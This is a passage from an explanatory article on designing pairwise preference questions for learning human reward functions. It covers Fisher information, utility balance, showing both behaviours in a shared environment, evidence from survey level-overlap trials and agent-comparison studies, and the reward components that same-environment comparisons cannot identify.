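This quantity is called Fisher information, which differs from the information gain in bits. It measures how precisely many answers would determine w. After n answers to the same question, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(nI). *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* (2004) uses the same expression, summed over several features, for surveys in which people choose between products.

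A larger difference in clearance increases Δ² but makes the answer more predictable, which reduces p(1 − p). She picks each path half the time only when Δ = 0 and the paths are identical. This maximizes p(1 − p), but the information is zero because Δ² is zero. If x = βwΔ, the information peaks where x(2p − 1) = 2, which gives x ≈ 2.4. At that point, she gives her usual answer about 92% of the time.

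| Usual answer given | βwΔ | Information, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 62% | 0.5 | 13% |
| 73% | 1 | 45% |
| 88% | 2 | 96% |
| 92% | 2.4 | 100% |
| 95% | 3 | 93% |
| 98% | 4 | 64% |

The exact figure matters little, since a pair provides at least 80% of the maximum if she gives her usual answer between about 83% and 97% of the time. At the maximum, the retest formula gives about 85% agreement, somewhat higher than in most of the human retests described above.

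To find the best pair, the researcher needs a rough estimate of β. If the program assumes that β is twice its true value, it will choose paths half as far apart as the best pair, and each answer will carry 58% of the maximum information. If it assumes half the true value, it will choose paths twice as far apart, and each answer will carry 42%. Underestimating β can therefore waste slightly more questions than overestimating it, although it is the safer mistake when the program interprets answers.

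The 92% figure applies only when the paths differ in a single feature. Suppose β = 1 and w is 0.1 units per centimetre. The best single-feature pair differs by 24 cm in width, and its Fisher information is about 44. Suppose the researcher also knows how much this person values her time, and slows the wider path down until the delay exactly cancels the benefit of the extra 24 cm. She will then choose each path half the time, but the information about w rises to 24² × 1/4 = 144, more than three times as much. A 50% split is ideal here because the paths still differ by 24 cm in width, so a small change in w would noticeably change how often she chooses each one.

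### The debate about utility balance

Survey designers call a question utility-balanced when its options are about equally attractive. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, argued that discrete choice experiments should use more of these questions. They used rough guesses about people's preferences to make the options in each question closer in appeal, whereas designers had traditionally assumed they knew nothing about what respondents valued. Across five designs, this reduced the number of respondents needed for a given level of error by 10–50%. The savings were smaller, but still substantial, when the guesses were badly wrong.

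Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found serious problems with utility balance, but mainly for a different kind of question, which asks how strongly people prefer one product to another. They studied a widely used survey program that asked such questions and used each person's earlier answers to find pairs that seemed nearly equal. In their simulation, this was 26.5% less efficient than a fixed design in which the features varied independently. If every pair is perfectly balanced, the expected strength of preference is always zero, even for someone who cares twice as much about every feature, so the answers can't show how much a person cares overall.

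The program also tended to overestimate how much people valued each feature, by a larger proportion for less important features. When it searched for a pair of nearly equal value, it was more likely to pick one that only looked equal because of errors in earlier answers. The real difference was then larger than expected, and the program overcorrected. In a simulated study of laptop bags, it estimated that people would pay $142 for a feature worth $150 to them. A company that could make the feature for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

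Hauser and Toubia nevertheless accept that utility balance can improve questions in which people simply choose an option. They note that one of Huber and Zwerina's designs had 11 balanced pairs out of 15, while the standard design had none, and was 33% more efficient. It was sensible to leave the other four pairs unbalanced, because if every pair were balanced, a careful person and a careless one would both split their choices evenly, and a researcher could not tell how large a person's weights are relative to the noise in their choices. Some one-sided pairs, like the one at 92%, provide that information.

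Hauser and Toubia also prove that the best choice questions become more balanced as people become more accurate. They measure balance by the gap in value between the options, so this result is consistent with the fixed figure of 92%. In the single-feature case, the best gap is 2.4/β, which shrinks as β rises while the probability of the usual answer stays the same.

Utility balance and information gain agree when the researcher is still very uncertain about the person, even though one favours even splits and the other favours confident answers. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15 units per centimetre, and the researcher chooses two paths that would be equally good if w were 0.1. If the paths differ by 60 cm of clearance, the program expects an even split, but the person will pick the path she prefers 95% of the time. With a difference of only 20 cm, this falls to 73%.

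Pairs that people can tell apart become harder to find as the program learns more. Once it has narrowed w down to 0.09 or 0.11, she picks the path she prefers only 65% of the time, even with the 60 cm pair. The width of the table limits how much larger the researcher can make the differences. Later questions therefore tend to be harder than earlier ones, so part of any rise in inconsistency during a session may come from the choice of questions rather than tiredness.

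### Statistical and response efficiency

So far β has been the same for every question. Survey designers distinguish between statistical efficiency and response efficiency. Statistical efficiency is how precisely the answers would determine people's preferences if every question produced the same amount of noise. Response efficiency is how little noise the questions produce. In the formula for Fisher information, statistical efficiency depends on Δ²p(1 − p) and response efficiency on β². If a designer doubles statistical efficiency by giving both options large advantages and disadvantages, but the comparison becomes so confusing that β falls by 30%, the two effects roughly cancel out, since 0.7² is 0.49.

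Researchers have disagreed about whether balanced questions make people's answers noisier for reasons beyond the smaller gap between the options. Hauser and Toubia cite several who thought that hard comparisons hold people's interest, or that people spend longer on them and so make fewer mistakes. In Hauser and Toubia's own data, however, the estimated response error was 16% larger among 80 people who answered balanced questions about laptop bags than among 88 who answered fixed ones. If the 16% refers to the standard deviation, each balanced answer carried about a quarter less information. Both groups rated how strongly they preferred one bag, so the result may not apply to simple choices.

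A researcher can check this with a retest. If agreement falls by more than the choice model predicts from the smaller gap between the options, the questions have probably become harder to answer in some other way, and the gain in statistical efficiency may not make up for this.

### Newer ways of choosing questions

Choosing questions by information gain does not always beat choosing them at random. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) simulated a robot learning a person's reward function and counted the questions it needed before it predicted 90% of preferences correctly. Random choice needed 958 questions, information gain 563, and a third method, Boundary Lookahead, 413. But the advantage of information gain shrank as the number of dimensions increased, and at the highest number tested it needed more questions than random choice. Noisier answers increased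 both the number of questions needed and the active methods' advantage over random choice.

The number of questions needed also depended on how close in reward the test pairs were. When the pairs differed by at least 0.08, Boundary Lookahead needed only about 50 questions. If people can barely distinguish the closest pairs, it may not be worth asking hundreds of extra questions to predict their answers.

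All of these methods use one β for the whole comparison. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature a separate β that can change from question to question. If the person isn't paying attention to a feature, its β is zero and it doesn't affect her choice. If two paths differ only in features she is ignoring, the method treats her choice as random, however large those differences are.

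In their method, the person first demonstrates the task, and the program estimates which features she demonstrated carefully, which she neglected and which are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the carefully demonstrated features, starts afresh on the neglected ones and assumes the irrelevant ones have almost no weight. It then chooses questions by information gain, so they focus on the neglected features. In simulations that included a robot carrying coffee past a laptop and a person, this starting point improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8%, and the gains were largest when there were few questions.

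When the robot also tells the person which features to consider, the program assumes that she ignores all the others and sets their β values in advance instead of measuring them. Suppose the robot asks her to judge only the tilt of the cup. The program then won't favour pairs of paths with similar clearance, because it assumes clearance can't affect her answer. If path A is better by 1 unit on tilt but path B is better by 4 on clearance, and she gives clearance half its usual weight, she will choose B 73% of the time, and the program's estimate of how much tilt matters to her will tend to be wrong. It would be safer to keep the other features as similar as possible, which Bıyık and colleagues encourage by penalising questions that mix several differences.

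## Showing both behaviours in the same environment

The easiest features to keep similar are those that have nothing to do with the behaviour. A researcher studying the coffee robot can record both paths on the same table, with the laptop in the same place and the cup starting from the same spot. Chatbot developers do something equivalent when they show two replies to the same prompt. Pairing recordings from different tables often takes less work, because any two recordings in the robot's log can form a question, but differences between the tables can influence the answer.

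### Misjudgements that cancel out

To say which of two recordings is better, someone has to estimate how cluttered the table is, how far away the laptop is and how easily the cup could slip. If she thinks the table under path A is more cluttered than it is, path A will look riskier than it was. If path B crosses a different table, this mistake counts against A alone. If both paths cross the same table, the mistake makes both look riskier, and the difference between them stays the same.

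A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose path B is better than path A by 1 unit. The person's impression of each recording is its true value plus two random errors, one about the environment with a variance of 1 and one about the behaviour with a variance of 0.25. She picks the recording that seems better. With different tables, all four errors are independent, so the difference between her two impressions has an error variance of 2 × (1 + 0.25) = 2.5. With a shared table, the environment error is the same for both recordings and cancels, leaving an error variance of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. If the errors are normally distributed, she picks path B with probability Φ(1/√variance), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

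| Tables | Error variance of the difference | Correct answers | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 2.5 | 74% | 0.17 |
| Same, half the environment error variance cancels | 1.5 | 79% | 0.26 |
| Same, all the environment error cancels | 0.5 | 92% | 0.60 |

With full cancellation, one answer about a shared table is worth about 3.6 answers about different tables. The standard deviation of the error falls by a factor of √5, which has roughly the same effect as more than doubling β.

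The middle row matters because a misjudgement about the environment can affect the two paths differently. Suppose the camera makes the gap beside the laptop look wider than it is on the left of the table, where only path A goes. Showing both paths on the same table doesn't help, because the error still favours A. Using the same table also helps little if people already judge tables accurately. If the environment error had a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the person would be right 88% of the time even with different tables.

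Statisticians call this technique blocking. An agronomist comparing two varieties of wheat plants both in every field, because good soil raises both yields and its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The fields can differ from one another, just as the table can change from question to question as long as both behaviours in each question are shown in the same environment. Planting the whole trial in one field, like using a single environment for every question, would cancel the effect of the soil equally well but would not test the varieties in other soils.

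Economists have a related explanation of why some choices are noisier than others. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes a framework in which the errors in a person's impressions of two options are correlated, and the correlation depends on how similar the options are. When options are easier to compare, the person senses the difference in value more precisely and chooses less randomly.

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) measures difficulty by how much the advantages and disadvantages of two options offset each other. For options with several attributes, it divides the overall difference in value by the sum of the absolute differences on each attribute. Suppose path B is 3 units better than path A on clearance and 1 unit worse on time. The overall difference is 2 and the sum is 4, so the ratio is 0.5. If path B also has better lighting, worth 2 units, and more clutter,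 which lowers its value by 2 units, the overall difference is still 2, but the ratio falls to 2/8 = 0.25. In one of the paper's datasets, people answered 16% of repeated questions inconsistently when the ratio was highest and nearly 30% when it was lowest. Part of that increase probably comes from smaller differences in value, which also lower the ratio.

Retest agreement may not show the benefit of sharing a table. If the person in the first example makes a new error about a table each time she sees it, sharing the table raises her retest agreement from 61% to 86%. If her error about each table stays the same and only her errors about the behaviour vary, agreement rises only from 83% to 86%, although the share of correct answers across many tables still rises from 74% to 92%. This is the problem of stable errors again, so a researcher comparing the two designs needs another measure besides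 retest agreement.

### Liking one environment better

A person may see both tables accurately but like one of them more. Suppose she finds a tidy wooden table pleasant to watch, which adds 3 units to the value she places on any recording made on it. The program has to infer whether she prefers path A by 1 unit or path B by 1 unit, and starts with equal probabilities for the two. If β = 1 and only path A is on the wooden table, she picks A 98% of the time if she prefers path A and 88% of the time if she prefers path B. Her retest agreement is 96% in the first case and 79% in the second. If both paths are on the same table, she picks the one she prefers 73% of the time, and her retest agreement is 61%.

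The question with different tables therefore gets much more consistent answers, but each answer gives only 0.03 bits of information about the two paths, compared with 0.16 bits when the table is shared. That calculation assumes the program has the correct value for how much she likes the wooden table. If it doesn't, it will count her answers as evidence that she prefers path A.

A researcher could balance the tables by putting each path on the wooden table half the time, just as swapping sides deals with position bias. Someone who prefers path B would then pick it 12% of the time when it is on the other table and 98% when it is on the wooden one. The average, 55%, correctly favours B, but by much less than the 73% from a shared table.

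All this assumes the table adds the same amount to both recordings. But people's preferences between behaviours can also depend on the environment, for example if she cares about clearance only when the laptop is open. A shared table doesn't remove this influence, nor should it, because the robot needs to learn when clearance matters. It does prevent the program from learning how much she likes the table itself. A researcher who wants to know that, or which of two prompts people would rather have answered well, needs some questions that compare across environments.

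### The value of the starting state

The starting position can affect an answer even if the person judges the tables correctly and likes them equally. The effect depends on whether people judge recordings by the reward collected or by regret, the two accounts that Knox and colleagues compared.

If people judge by the reward collected (the partial-return model), their answer depends on Σr₁ − Σr₂, the total reward in recording 1 minus the total in recording 2.

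For the regret model, let V(s) be the most reward that the robot could still collect from state s onwards. If chance plays no part, the regret of a recording is

regret = V(start) − (Σr + V(end))

This is the best total available at the start, minus the reward collected so far and the best that is still available at the end. A robot that makes no mistakes has zero regret, however bad its starting position. The person tends to choose the recording with less regret, so the gap that decides the answer is

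regret₂ − regret₁ = (Σr₁ − Σr₂) + (V(end₁) − V(end₂)) − (V(start₁) − V(start₂))

If both recordings start in the same state, the last bracket is zero. If both also run to the end of the task, the robot has no more reward to collect, so V(end) is zero for both. Only Σr₁ − Σr₂ remains, so the two models make the same prediction.

Suppose recording 1 starts from a clear position worth 10 units, collects 3 units and ends in a position worth 5. Its regret is 10 − (3 + 5) = 2. Recording 2 starts with the cup hemmed in behind the laptop, a position worth 4, collects 1 unit and ends in a position worth 3. Its regret is 4 − (1 + 3) = 0. With β = 1, the partial-return model predicts an 88% chance that people pick recording 1, and the regret model predicts an 88% chance that they pick recording 2. A program that interprets their answer with the wrong model will therefore draw the opposite conclusion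 from it.

People seem to fall between the two models. Knox and colleagues fitted a model that estimated the weight of each part from the data. If collected reward has a weight of 1, the regret model gives the end state a weight of 1 and the starting state a weight of −1, while the partial-return model gives both a weight of zero. The fitted weights were 0.94 and −0.53, so people weighted the end state almost as heavily as the regret model does, but the starting state only about half as heavily. In the example, these weights give a gap of 2 + 0.94 × 2 − 0.53 × 6 = 0.7, so people would choose recording 1 about 67% of the time.

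When both recordings start from the same state, the uncertain weight people give to the starting state doesn't affect the prediction, because it multiplies a difference of zero. If both started from the clear position and the other numbers stayed the same, the regret model would give a gap of 4 and the fitted model a gap of 3.9, and both would predict that people choose recording 1 in 98% of cases. The partial-return model would still predict 88%, which differs from the other two because the recordings end in states of different value.

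These differences between models are modest compared with the noise in people's answers. On unseen data, the mean loss was 0.69 for pure guessing, which corresponds to a typical probability of 50% for the answers people actually gave. It was 0.62 for partial return (54%), 0.57 for regret (56%) and 0.55 for the fitted weights (58%). Getting the starting state right would therefore help, but most of the uncertainty about people's answers would remain.

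Starting both recordings from the same position also spares people a difficult judgement. To judge regret from two different starting positions, a person has to work out the best the robot could have done from each. Knox and colleagues designed their task so that people could easily recognise bad behaviour but would struggle to find the best behaviour from most positions. With a shared start, a mistake about the best possible result affects both recordings equally, so it cancels out when they are compared.

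*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a third model, which leaves out the starting state. In this model, people judge a recording by Σr + V(end), where V is the person's own estimate of what will happen next and may be wrong. A shared start then makes no difference, but making both recordings end in the same state helps because the two estimates cancel.

The experiment used simulated people and a robot on a 5 × 5 grid. When the recordings in each pair ended in different places, the program needed about 15,000 comparisons to learn the reward function to within a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making every recording end in the same place sped up learning, and the advantage grew when the simulated people's expectations about the future influenced their choices more.

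Their opening example also shows a mistake that a shared environment does not cancel. A robot has to reach some treasure on a grid, and one of two recordings shows it moving left, towards a dead end. Someone who mistakenly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right will prefer this recording. Both recordings use the same grid and start from the same square, but the belief raises the value of only one of the end states.

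For the coffee robot, the simplest solution is to let both recordings run until the cup reaches the same place on the far side of the table. The starting and ending states then match, and all three models depend only on what the robot did in between. This isn't always possible with long tasks, where researchers often show short excerpts.

### The evidence from level overlap

The best experimental evidence comes from discrete choice experiments, in which a designer can give some attributes the same level in both options. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, tested this overlap in a randomised trial. Of the 3,320 Dutch adults who took part, 3,027 reached the choice questions. Each question described two states of ill health and asked which the person preferred. The states were described by five attributes with five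 levels each (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression). Everyone received 21 questions in random order.

The trial had five groups. In two of them, all five attributes differed between the options. In the other three, the options had the same level on three attributes and differed on two. Some groups also had visual aids, either shades of purple that darkened with the severity of a health problem or highlighting of the attributes that differed.

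| Design | Dropped out during the choices | Relative consistency | "I could easily choose" (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, no colour | 13.7% | 0.75 | 3.9 |
| No overlap, purple | 9.8% | 0.76 | 4.1 |
| Overlap, no colour | 9.6% | 1.00 | 4.4 |
| Overlap, highlighting | 8.2% | 1.23 | 4.2 |
| Overlap, purple | 7.3% | 1.25 | 4.4 |

Relative consistency is a group's β divided by the average β of all five groups. Overlap alone raised β by 33%. Colour alone had almost no effect, but overlap with highlighting raised β by 64% and overlap with purple raised it by 67%. If a pair of options has a flip rate of 12%, raising β by 33% reduces the flip rate to 6.5% and increases the information in each answer from 0.47 to 0.65 bits.

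With overlap, people also found it easier to spot the differences (5.4 on the same seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 with neither overlap nor colour) and were less likely to agree that there were too many questions. Without overlap, people were about a fifth less consistent than usual on the first three questions, as if they were still learning how to answer. The groups with overlap showed no such dip. None of the groups became less consistent towards the end, so the trial could not show whether overlap prevents fatigue.

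These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because people were randomly assigned to groups and more than 500 in each group completed the choices. However, Jonker and colleagues inferred consistency from how well a choice model fitted the answers, not from retest agreement, and they assumed that average preferences were the same in every group. When they relaxed this assumption, overlap had changed the estimated preferences somewhat, by reducing the extra weight that people gave to the first and last attributes on the list, but the estimates of consistency hardly changed.

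Dropouts could also distort the comparison, since the hardest design lost nearly twice as many people as the easiest. Those who left tended to be older and slightly less educated. If they would also have given noisier answers, the people who remained in the hardest design were unusually consistent, and the trial underestimates the benefit of overlap.

A companion study with the same five designs suggests one reason why overlap works. It estimated that people considered only two of the five attributes on average when the design used neither overlap nor colour. Either one raised this to three, and both together raised it to four. Someone who decides mainly by pain can ignore everything else when the options differ in pain, but has to consider something else when the pain is the same.

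Considering more attributes does not automatically make people more consistent, though. Colour alone increased the number of attributes people considered but not their consistency, and someone who always decides by pain alone can be perfectly consistent. When a person considers more attributes, it helps a learning program find out how they value the ones besides pain. But the program may overestimate how much those attributes matter when the person chooses between options that differ in every way, as real options often do. Jonker and colleagues nevertheless regard the more even attention as an improvement.

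### What overlap costs

An attribute that is the same in both options can't influence the answer, so the answer provides no information about its weight. The Fisher information, β²Δ²p(1 − p), is zero because the difference Δ is zero. If overlap halves the number of questions in which an attribute varies, it halves the information about that attribute's weight, unless β rises. If the choices are as evenly split as before, the information is proportional to β², so β has to rise by a factor of √2, or about 41%, to make up the loss.

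In the trial by Jonker and colleagues, the designs with overlap varied two attributes per question instead of five. If each attribute varied equally often, it varied in two-fifths as many questions, so β had to rise by about 58% (a factor of √2.5) to keep the information per question the same. Overlap alone raised β by a factor of 1.33, which gives only 71% of the original information (0.4 × 1.33²). Overlap with highlighting gave about 108%, and overlap with purple about 112%. The combined designs therefore made choices much more consistent but gave only slightly more information per question.

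The calculation is rough because overlap also changes how one-sided the choices are. When fewer attributes differ, the gap in value tends to be smaller, which raises p(1 − p), while a higher β lowers it. Lower dropout also yields a few per cent more answers. Jonker and colleagues suspect that the best amount of overlap lies between the three attributes in their trial and the minimal overlap in an earlier study, which had a fairly small effect on consistency.

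Showing both behaviours at the same table loses much less of the information that researchers want. In the health survey, the researchers wanted to know the weight of every attribute they held constant. With the robot, the researcher keeps the lighting, clutter and laptop position constant, and may not care how much people like them. Clearance, speed and tilt can still vary in every question, so even a small rise in β is worthwhile.

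The disadvantage of a shared table increases if the table limits how different the two paths can be. With different tables, the researcher could show a path with 5 cm of clearance on a narrow table and one with 60 cm on a wide table. On a shared table of medium width, the largest possible difference might be 30% smaller. Because information depends on Δ² as well as β², β would have to rise by about 43% (1/0.7) to compensate. Choosing wide tables avoids most of the problem, although the answers then come mostly from wide tables.

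### How far the survey evidence applies to recordings

Level overlap and a shared environment both remove differences that a person would otherwise have to weigh up. A shared environment therefore plausibly increases β too, but the figure for recordings could be higher or lower than 33%.

Recordings might benefit more than surveys because people have to judge what they see, and they can misjudge things like the distance between a moving cup and a laptop. Most of the cancellation in the earlier example comes from errors of this kind. Survey respondents may imagine "moderate pain" incorrectly, and overlap would cancel some of that error, but they don't have to judge by eye how severe the pain is. A recording also contains many details that the researcher never chose, such as reflections and background objects, and a different table changes all of them together.

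There are also reasons to expect a smaller benefit. In a written table, people can see at a glance that two levels are identical. With two recordings, they may not notice that the laptop is in the same place, particularly if they watch one after the other. The trial's results for colour suggest that this matters, since highlighting the differences roughly doubled the effect of overlap. If both recordings use the same table, the researcher can give similar help by drawing both paths on one picture. Finally, people may find it easy to ignore a table that has nothing to do with the task, whereas they can't ignore a difference in pain when comparing states of health. If so, using different tables would add little noise.

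### Tests with agents

In the closest study with agents, *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) asked 74 people to compare agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. The three agents had average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000, so each comparison had a correct answer. One group watched a separate video of each agent, made of five clips from the moments when that agent's choice of move mattered most according to its own estimates. The other group watched clips in which both agents started from the same position and then moved differently.

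To make the shared clips, a program ran one agent and checked at every step what the other would have done. When they disagreed, it let the second agent take over for a few steps, recorded the result and returned to the point of disagreement. It then repeated the process with the agents' roles reversed.

People who watched the shared clips identified the better agent significantly more often in all three comparisons. Several people in the other group commented that the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one of its clips showed the frog jumping back and forth between logs. This may be one reason they did worse, since they could not see what the weaker agent would have done in the same position. The two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were.

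The groups differed in more than the starting position. The shared clips showed both agents on screen at once, which by itself makes comparison easier. The program also selected shared clips in which the agents ended up in positions of very different value, while the separate clips showed moments that were important for one agent, where both agents might well have made the same move. Larger differences make questions easier whether or not the environment is shared. The study therefore shows that the combination works, but not how much of the benefit comes from the shared position. It also measured accuracy, not whether people would give the same answer again.

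The second experiment by Amitai and Amir had mixed results. Forty-five people watched agents driving on a motorway and judged which agent cared more about, for example, speed or keeping its distance from other cars. In one comparison, people gave significantly more correct answers with shared clips, mostly because the separate clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. In the other comparison, people did somewhat worse on one question with shared clips, but not significantly. Both agents started from the same position in those clips, but one agent's lane happened to be empty, so it drove faster than usual and looked less considerate than it was.

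The data from Knox and colleagues better isolate the effect of the starting state. In the first stage of their study, they sorted pairs of recordings by the difference in collected reward and the difference in how much each robot's position improved or worsened. Within each combination, they sampled separately from pairs with the same starting state and pairs with different ones. They did this for recordings that reached the end of the task and for recordings that did not. A researcher can therefore compare same-start and different-start pairs with equal gaps in reward and regret, which rules out the explanation that one kind of pair was easier to judge.

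Knox and colleagues pooled these groups in their main results, but they have published the data. If people's answers in same-start pairs fit the choice model with a higher β than their answers in different-start pairs, that would support the argument about starting states. But most of the 1,245 pairs have only one or two answers, from different people, so the data can't measure retest agreement. Every recording also comes from the same 10 × 10 map, so even the different-start pairs share most of their environment.

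Researchers often evaluate agents in matching environments to make the comparison fair, but they haven't tested whether people judge better as a result. For *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) collected 3,049 comparisons of agents and human players carrying out tasks in the video game Minecraft, such as finding a cave or building a house. They recommend that everyone test new agents on the same set of seeds, the numbers from which the game generates its worlds.

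This prevents an agent from ranking highly because it happened to get easier worlds. It doesn't guarantee that the two videos in a question show the same world, and when the worlds differ, a judge may favour the agent that started beside a cave. Such luck averages out over enough questions, but each answer is still noisier than if both agents had started in the same place. The dataset records which videos the judges saw, so anyone who can identify the seed behind each video could check whether judgements fit the agents' overall rankings better when both videos show the same world.

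*RoboArena* (2025) applies the shared-environment design to physical robots. Evaluators choose their own tasks and scenes and compare two control programs without knowing which is which. According to *RoboColosseum* (2026), they run the two programs one after the other in matched scenes, and the rankings from 612 comparisons at seven institutions were closer to those from an exhaustive evaluation than the rankings from conventional single-site tests were. This is encouraging for researchers who want to change the environment between questions while matching it within each one. However, the conventional tests also differed in the number and variety of tasks, and the project did not test unmatched scenes.

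### A trial that would isolate the effect

No published trial appears to have tested whether people give better answers about the same pair of behaviours when both are shown in the same environment rather than in different ones. Such a trial would be fairly simple to run. For each contrast, such as a wide path against a straight one, the researcher would record each path on each of two tables. This would produce four recordings, A₁, B₁, A₂ and B₂, where the letter shows the path and the number shows the table. People would compare A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂ in the shared-table questions, and A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁ in the different-table questions.

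Both designs then use exactly the same recordings, and the average gap in value is the same as well:

(A₁ − B₁) + (A₂ − B₂) = (A₁ − B₂) + (A₂ − B₁)

The individual gaps can still differ if people like one table better, since that raises the gap in one of the different-table questions and lowers it in the other. This is part of the effect that the trial should measure. A third set of questions could use one table with two starting positions, to separate the effect of the starting position from that of the table.

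Each person should answer questions of every kind, then answer them again in a test–retest check like the one described earlier. Detecting a ten-point difference in agreement would take roughly 300 independent repeats per design. Forty contrasts would need 160 recordings, which a simulator can easily produce.

The researcher should measure more than retest agreement, which can miss most of the benefit of a shared table or even be higher for the worse design, as the earlier examples show. The researcher should also fit a reward function to the same number of first-session answers from each design and test how well it predicts people's choices about new paths on new tables. Half of the test questions should compare paths on a shared table and half should compare paths on different tables, because using only one kind would give an advantage to the design trained on that kind. The model fitted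 to the different-table answers should include a value for each table, as a competent analyst's model would.

A stable error can improve predictions of later choices, because someone who always misjudges distances from one camera will do so in the test questions too. Changing the camera between training and test would reduce this problem. The researcher could also give some participants a rule for judging the paths and count how often they apply it correctly. Knox and colleagues similarly taught people the dollar value of each event in their delivery task.

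If sharing the table improved both retest agreement and prediction, people were probably misjudging the different tables in a new way each time. If it improved prediction but left agreement unchanged, the likely causes would be stable misjudgements or a liking for particular tables. Either would tend to make a person choose the path on table 1, both in A₁ against B₂ and in A₂ against B₁. Participants with a known rule would help to distinguish the two, because they have a reason to ignore which table they like but may still misjudge the distances. If agreement rose but prediction did not improve, the shared table would have made the questions easier to answer consistently without making the answers more useful.

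## What a single environment cannot show

A researcher can use one table for the whole study or change tables from question to question. The two designs differ in how much a learning program can infer about other tables, but if both paths in each question share a table, neither design shows how much the person values the table itself.

### The value of the environment

Suppose a person values the wide path at 6 units and the straight path at 5 on a kitchen table. On an office desk she values them at only 2 and 1, because she mostly wants her coffee in the kitchen. A program that assigns the wide and straight paths values of 1 and 0 in the kitchen, and 11 and 10 in the office, will predict her answers just as well if each question compares paths on the same table, because the difference between the two paths is always 1.

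In general, let x be the environment or prompt, y the behaviour, and c(x) any amount that depends only on x. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), then

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

and the choice model gives the same probabilities for r′ as for r. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition about prompts. It applies to most chatbot reward models, because the standard training method, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, compares two replies to one prompt and uses only the difference between their scores. More answers don't help, and neither do steadier ones.

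The program usually makes assumptions that limit c(x). If the reward is a weighted sum of clearance and time, with the same weights everywhere, then same-table answers determine those weights. The program can then use them to compare a roomy path on one table with a cramped path on another. It still can't learn the value of anything both recordings always share, such as the room or the lighting.

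This often makes no difference. A robot crossing a given table only has to pick the better path there, and a chatbot only has to pick the better reply to the prompt it has received. The missing amount matters when the system can choose its environment. If the robot has time to deliver one cup, the program above will send it to the office, where the best path is worth 2, instead of the kitchen, where the best path is worth 6. It also matters when developers compare scores across prompts, for example by keeping the top tenth of all replies for further training or by having the chatbot decline to answer when its best reply scores below some cut-off. An arbitrary c(x) would then partly determine which prompts have their replies kept and which prompts the chatbot declines.

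*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) describes a related problem that arises when recordings have equal length. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both totals equally, so it has no effect on the answers, but it can change what an agent learns to do. In the paper's example, an agent has to reach a goal past a box. The quick route takes 5 steps and irreversibly pushes the box into a corner, while the safe route takes 7. With +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for the push and 0 otherwise, the quick route earns 0 and the safe route 1. Subtracting 1 from the reward for every step changes these totals to −5 and −6, so the agent will push the box. Any subtraction of more than half a unit per step reverses the ranking.

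Showing both routes from start to finish would solve this, because the recordings would then differ in length and the constant would no longer cancel. Frye and Feige instead train the agent directly on which actions people prefer, without estimating a reward.

### Features that never differ

A single table has all these limits and others. Suppose the table in the study holds fruit but no electronics. The person dislikes long paths, with a penalty of 1 per unit of length, and strongly dislikes the cup passing over electronics, with a penalty of 2 for each point on the path where it does. The program can learn the length penalty from her answers. But no path in the study passes over electronics, so her answers would be the same whether that penalty were 2, 0 or 100. If the program's estimate of it starts with an average of zero, the average will still be zero after a thousand questions.

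The robot then moves to a desk with a laptop. The straight path is 10 long and passes over the laptop at three points, so it is worth −16 to her. The detour is 12 long and is worth −12. The program scores the straight path at −10 and the detour at −12, so it sends the coffee over the laptop.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the general result. For a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, they bound the error in the estimated weights after n comparisons:

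‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here θ* is the true set of weights, θ̂ the estimate, C a constant and δ the chance that the bound fails. The subscript Σ means that the bound measures error only along the feature differences that appeared in the comparisons. If no pair differed in electronics, an error in the weight on electronics adds nothing to the left-hand side, so the bound can shrink towards zero while that weight remains completely wrong.

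Even when features do vary, it can also be impossible to tell how much a person values each one. Suppose the layout of the table means that every extra 10 cm of clearance takes the robot 1 second. Someone who values clearance at 0.3 units per centimetre and time at 2 units per second gains 3 − 2 = 1 unit from each extra 10 cm. Someone who values them at 0.15 and 0.5 gains 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 unit, so no number of questions about this table could tell the two people apart. On a table where the same clearance takes 2 seconds, the first person loses 1 unit by taking the wider path and the second gains half a unit, so a single question could distinguish them.

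Changing the table between questions helps only if the two paths in a question differ in the relevant feature. If a laptop is in the far corner and both paths avoid it, a person's choice between them doesn't show how they feel about passing near a laptop.

Zhu and colleagues also show that a program's performance depends on how it uses an incomplete reward estimate. For any number of comparisons, there are problems in which a policy that maximises the best-fitting reward falls well short of the best policy. A pessimistic policy, which marks down behaviour that the data cover poorly, approaches the best policy as the number of comparisons grows, provided the data cover the best policy's behaviour well enough. On the desk, a pessimistic robot would take the detour because its data don't show how bad it is to carry coffee over a laptop.

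### CRED: choosing the environment as well as the paths

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that designs a new environment for each question. One of its test tasks is almost the same as the coffee example. A robot arm carries a cup across a table that holds fruit, a laptop, a phone, glasses, headphones, a camera and a piggy bank, and must learn which of them to avoid.

CRED keeps a probability distribution over the person's reward weights and looks for the question with the largest information gain, F. It does this with one search inside another:

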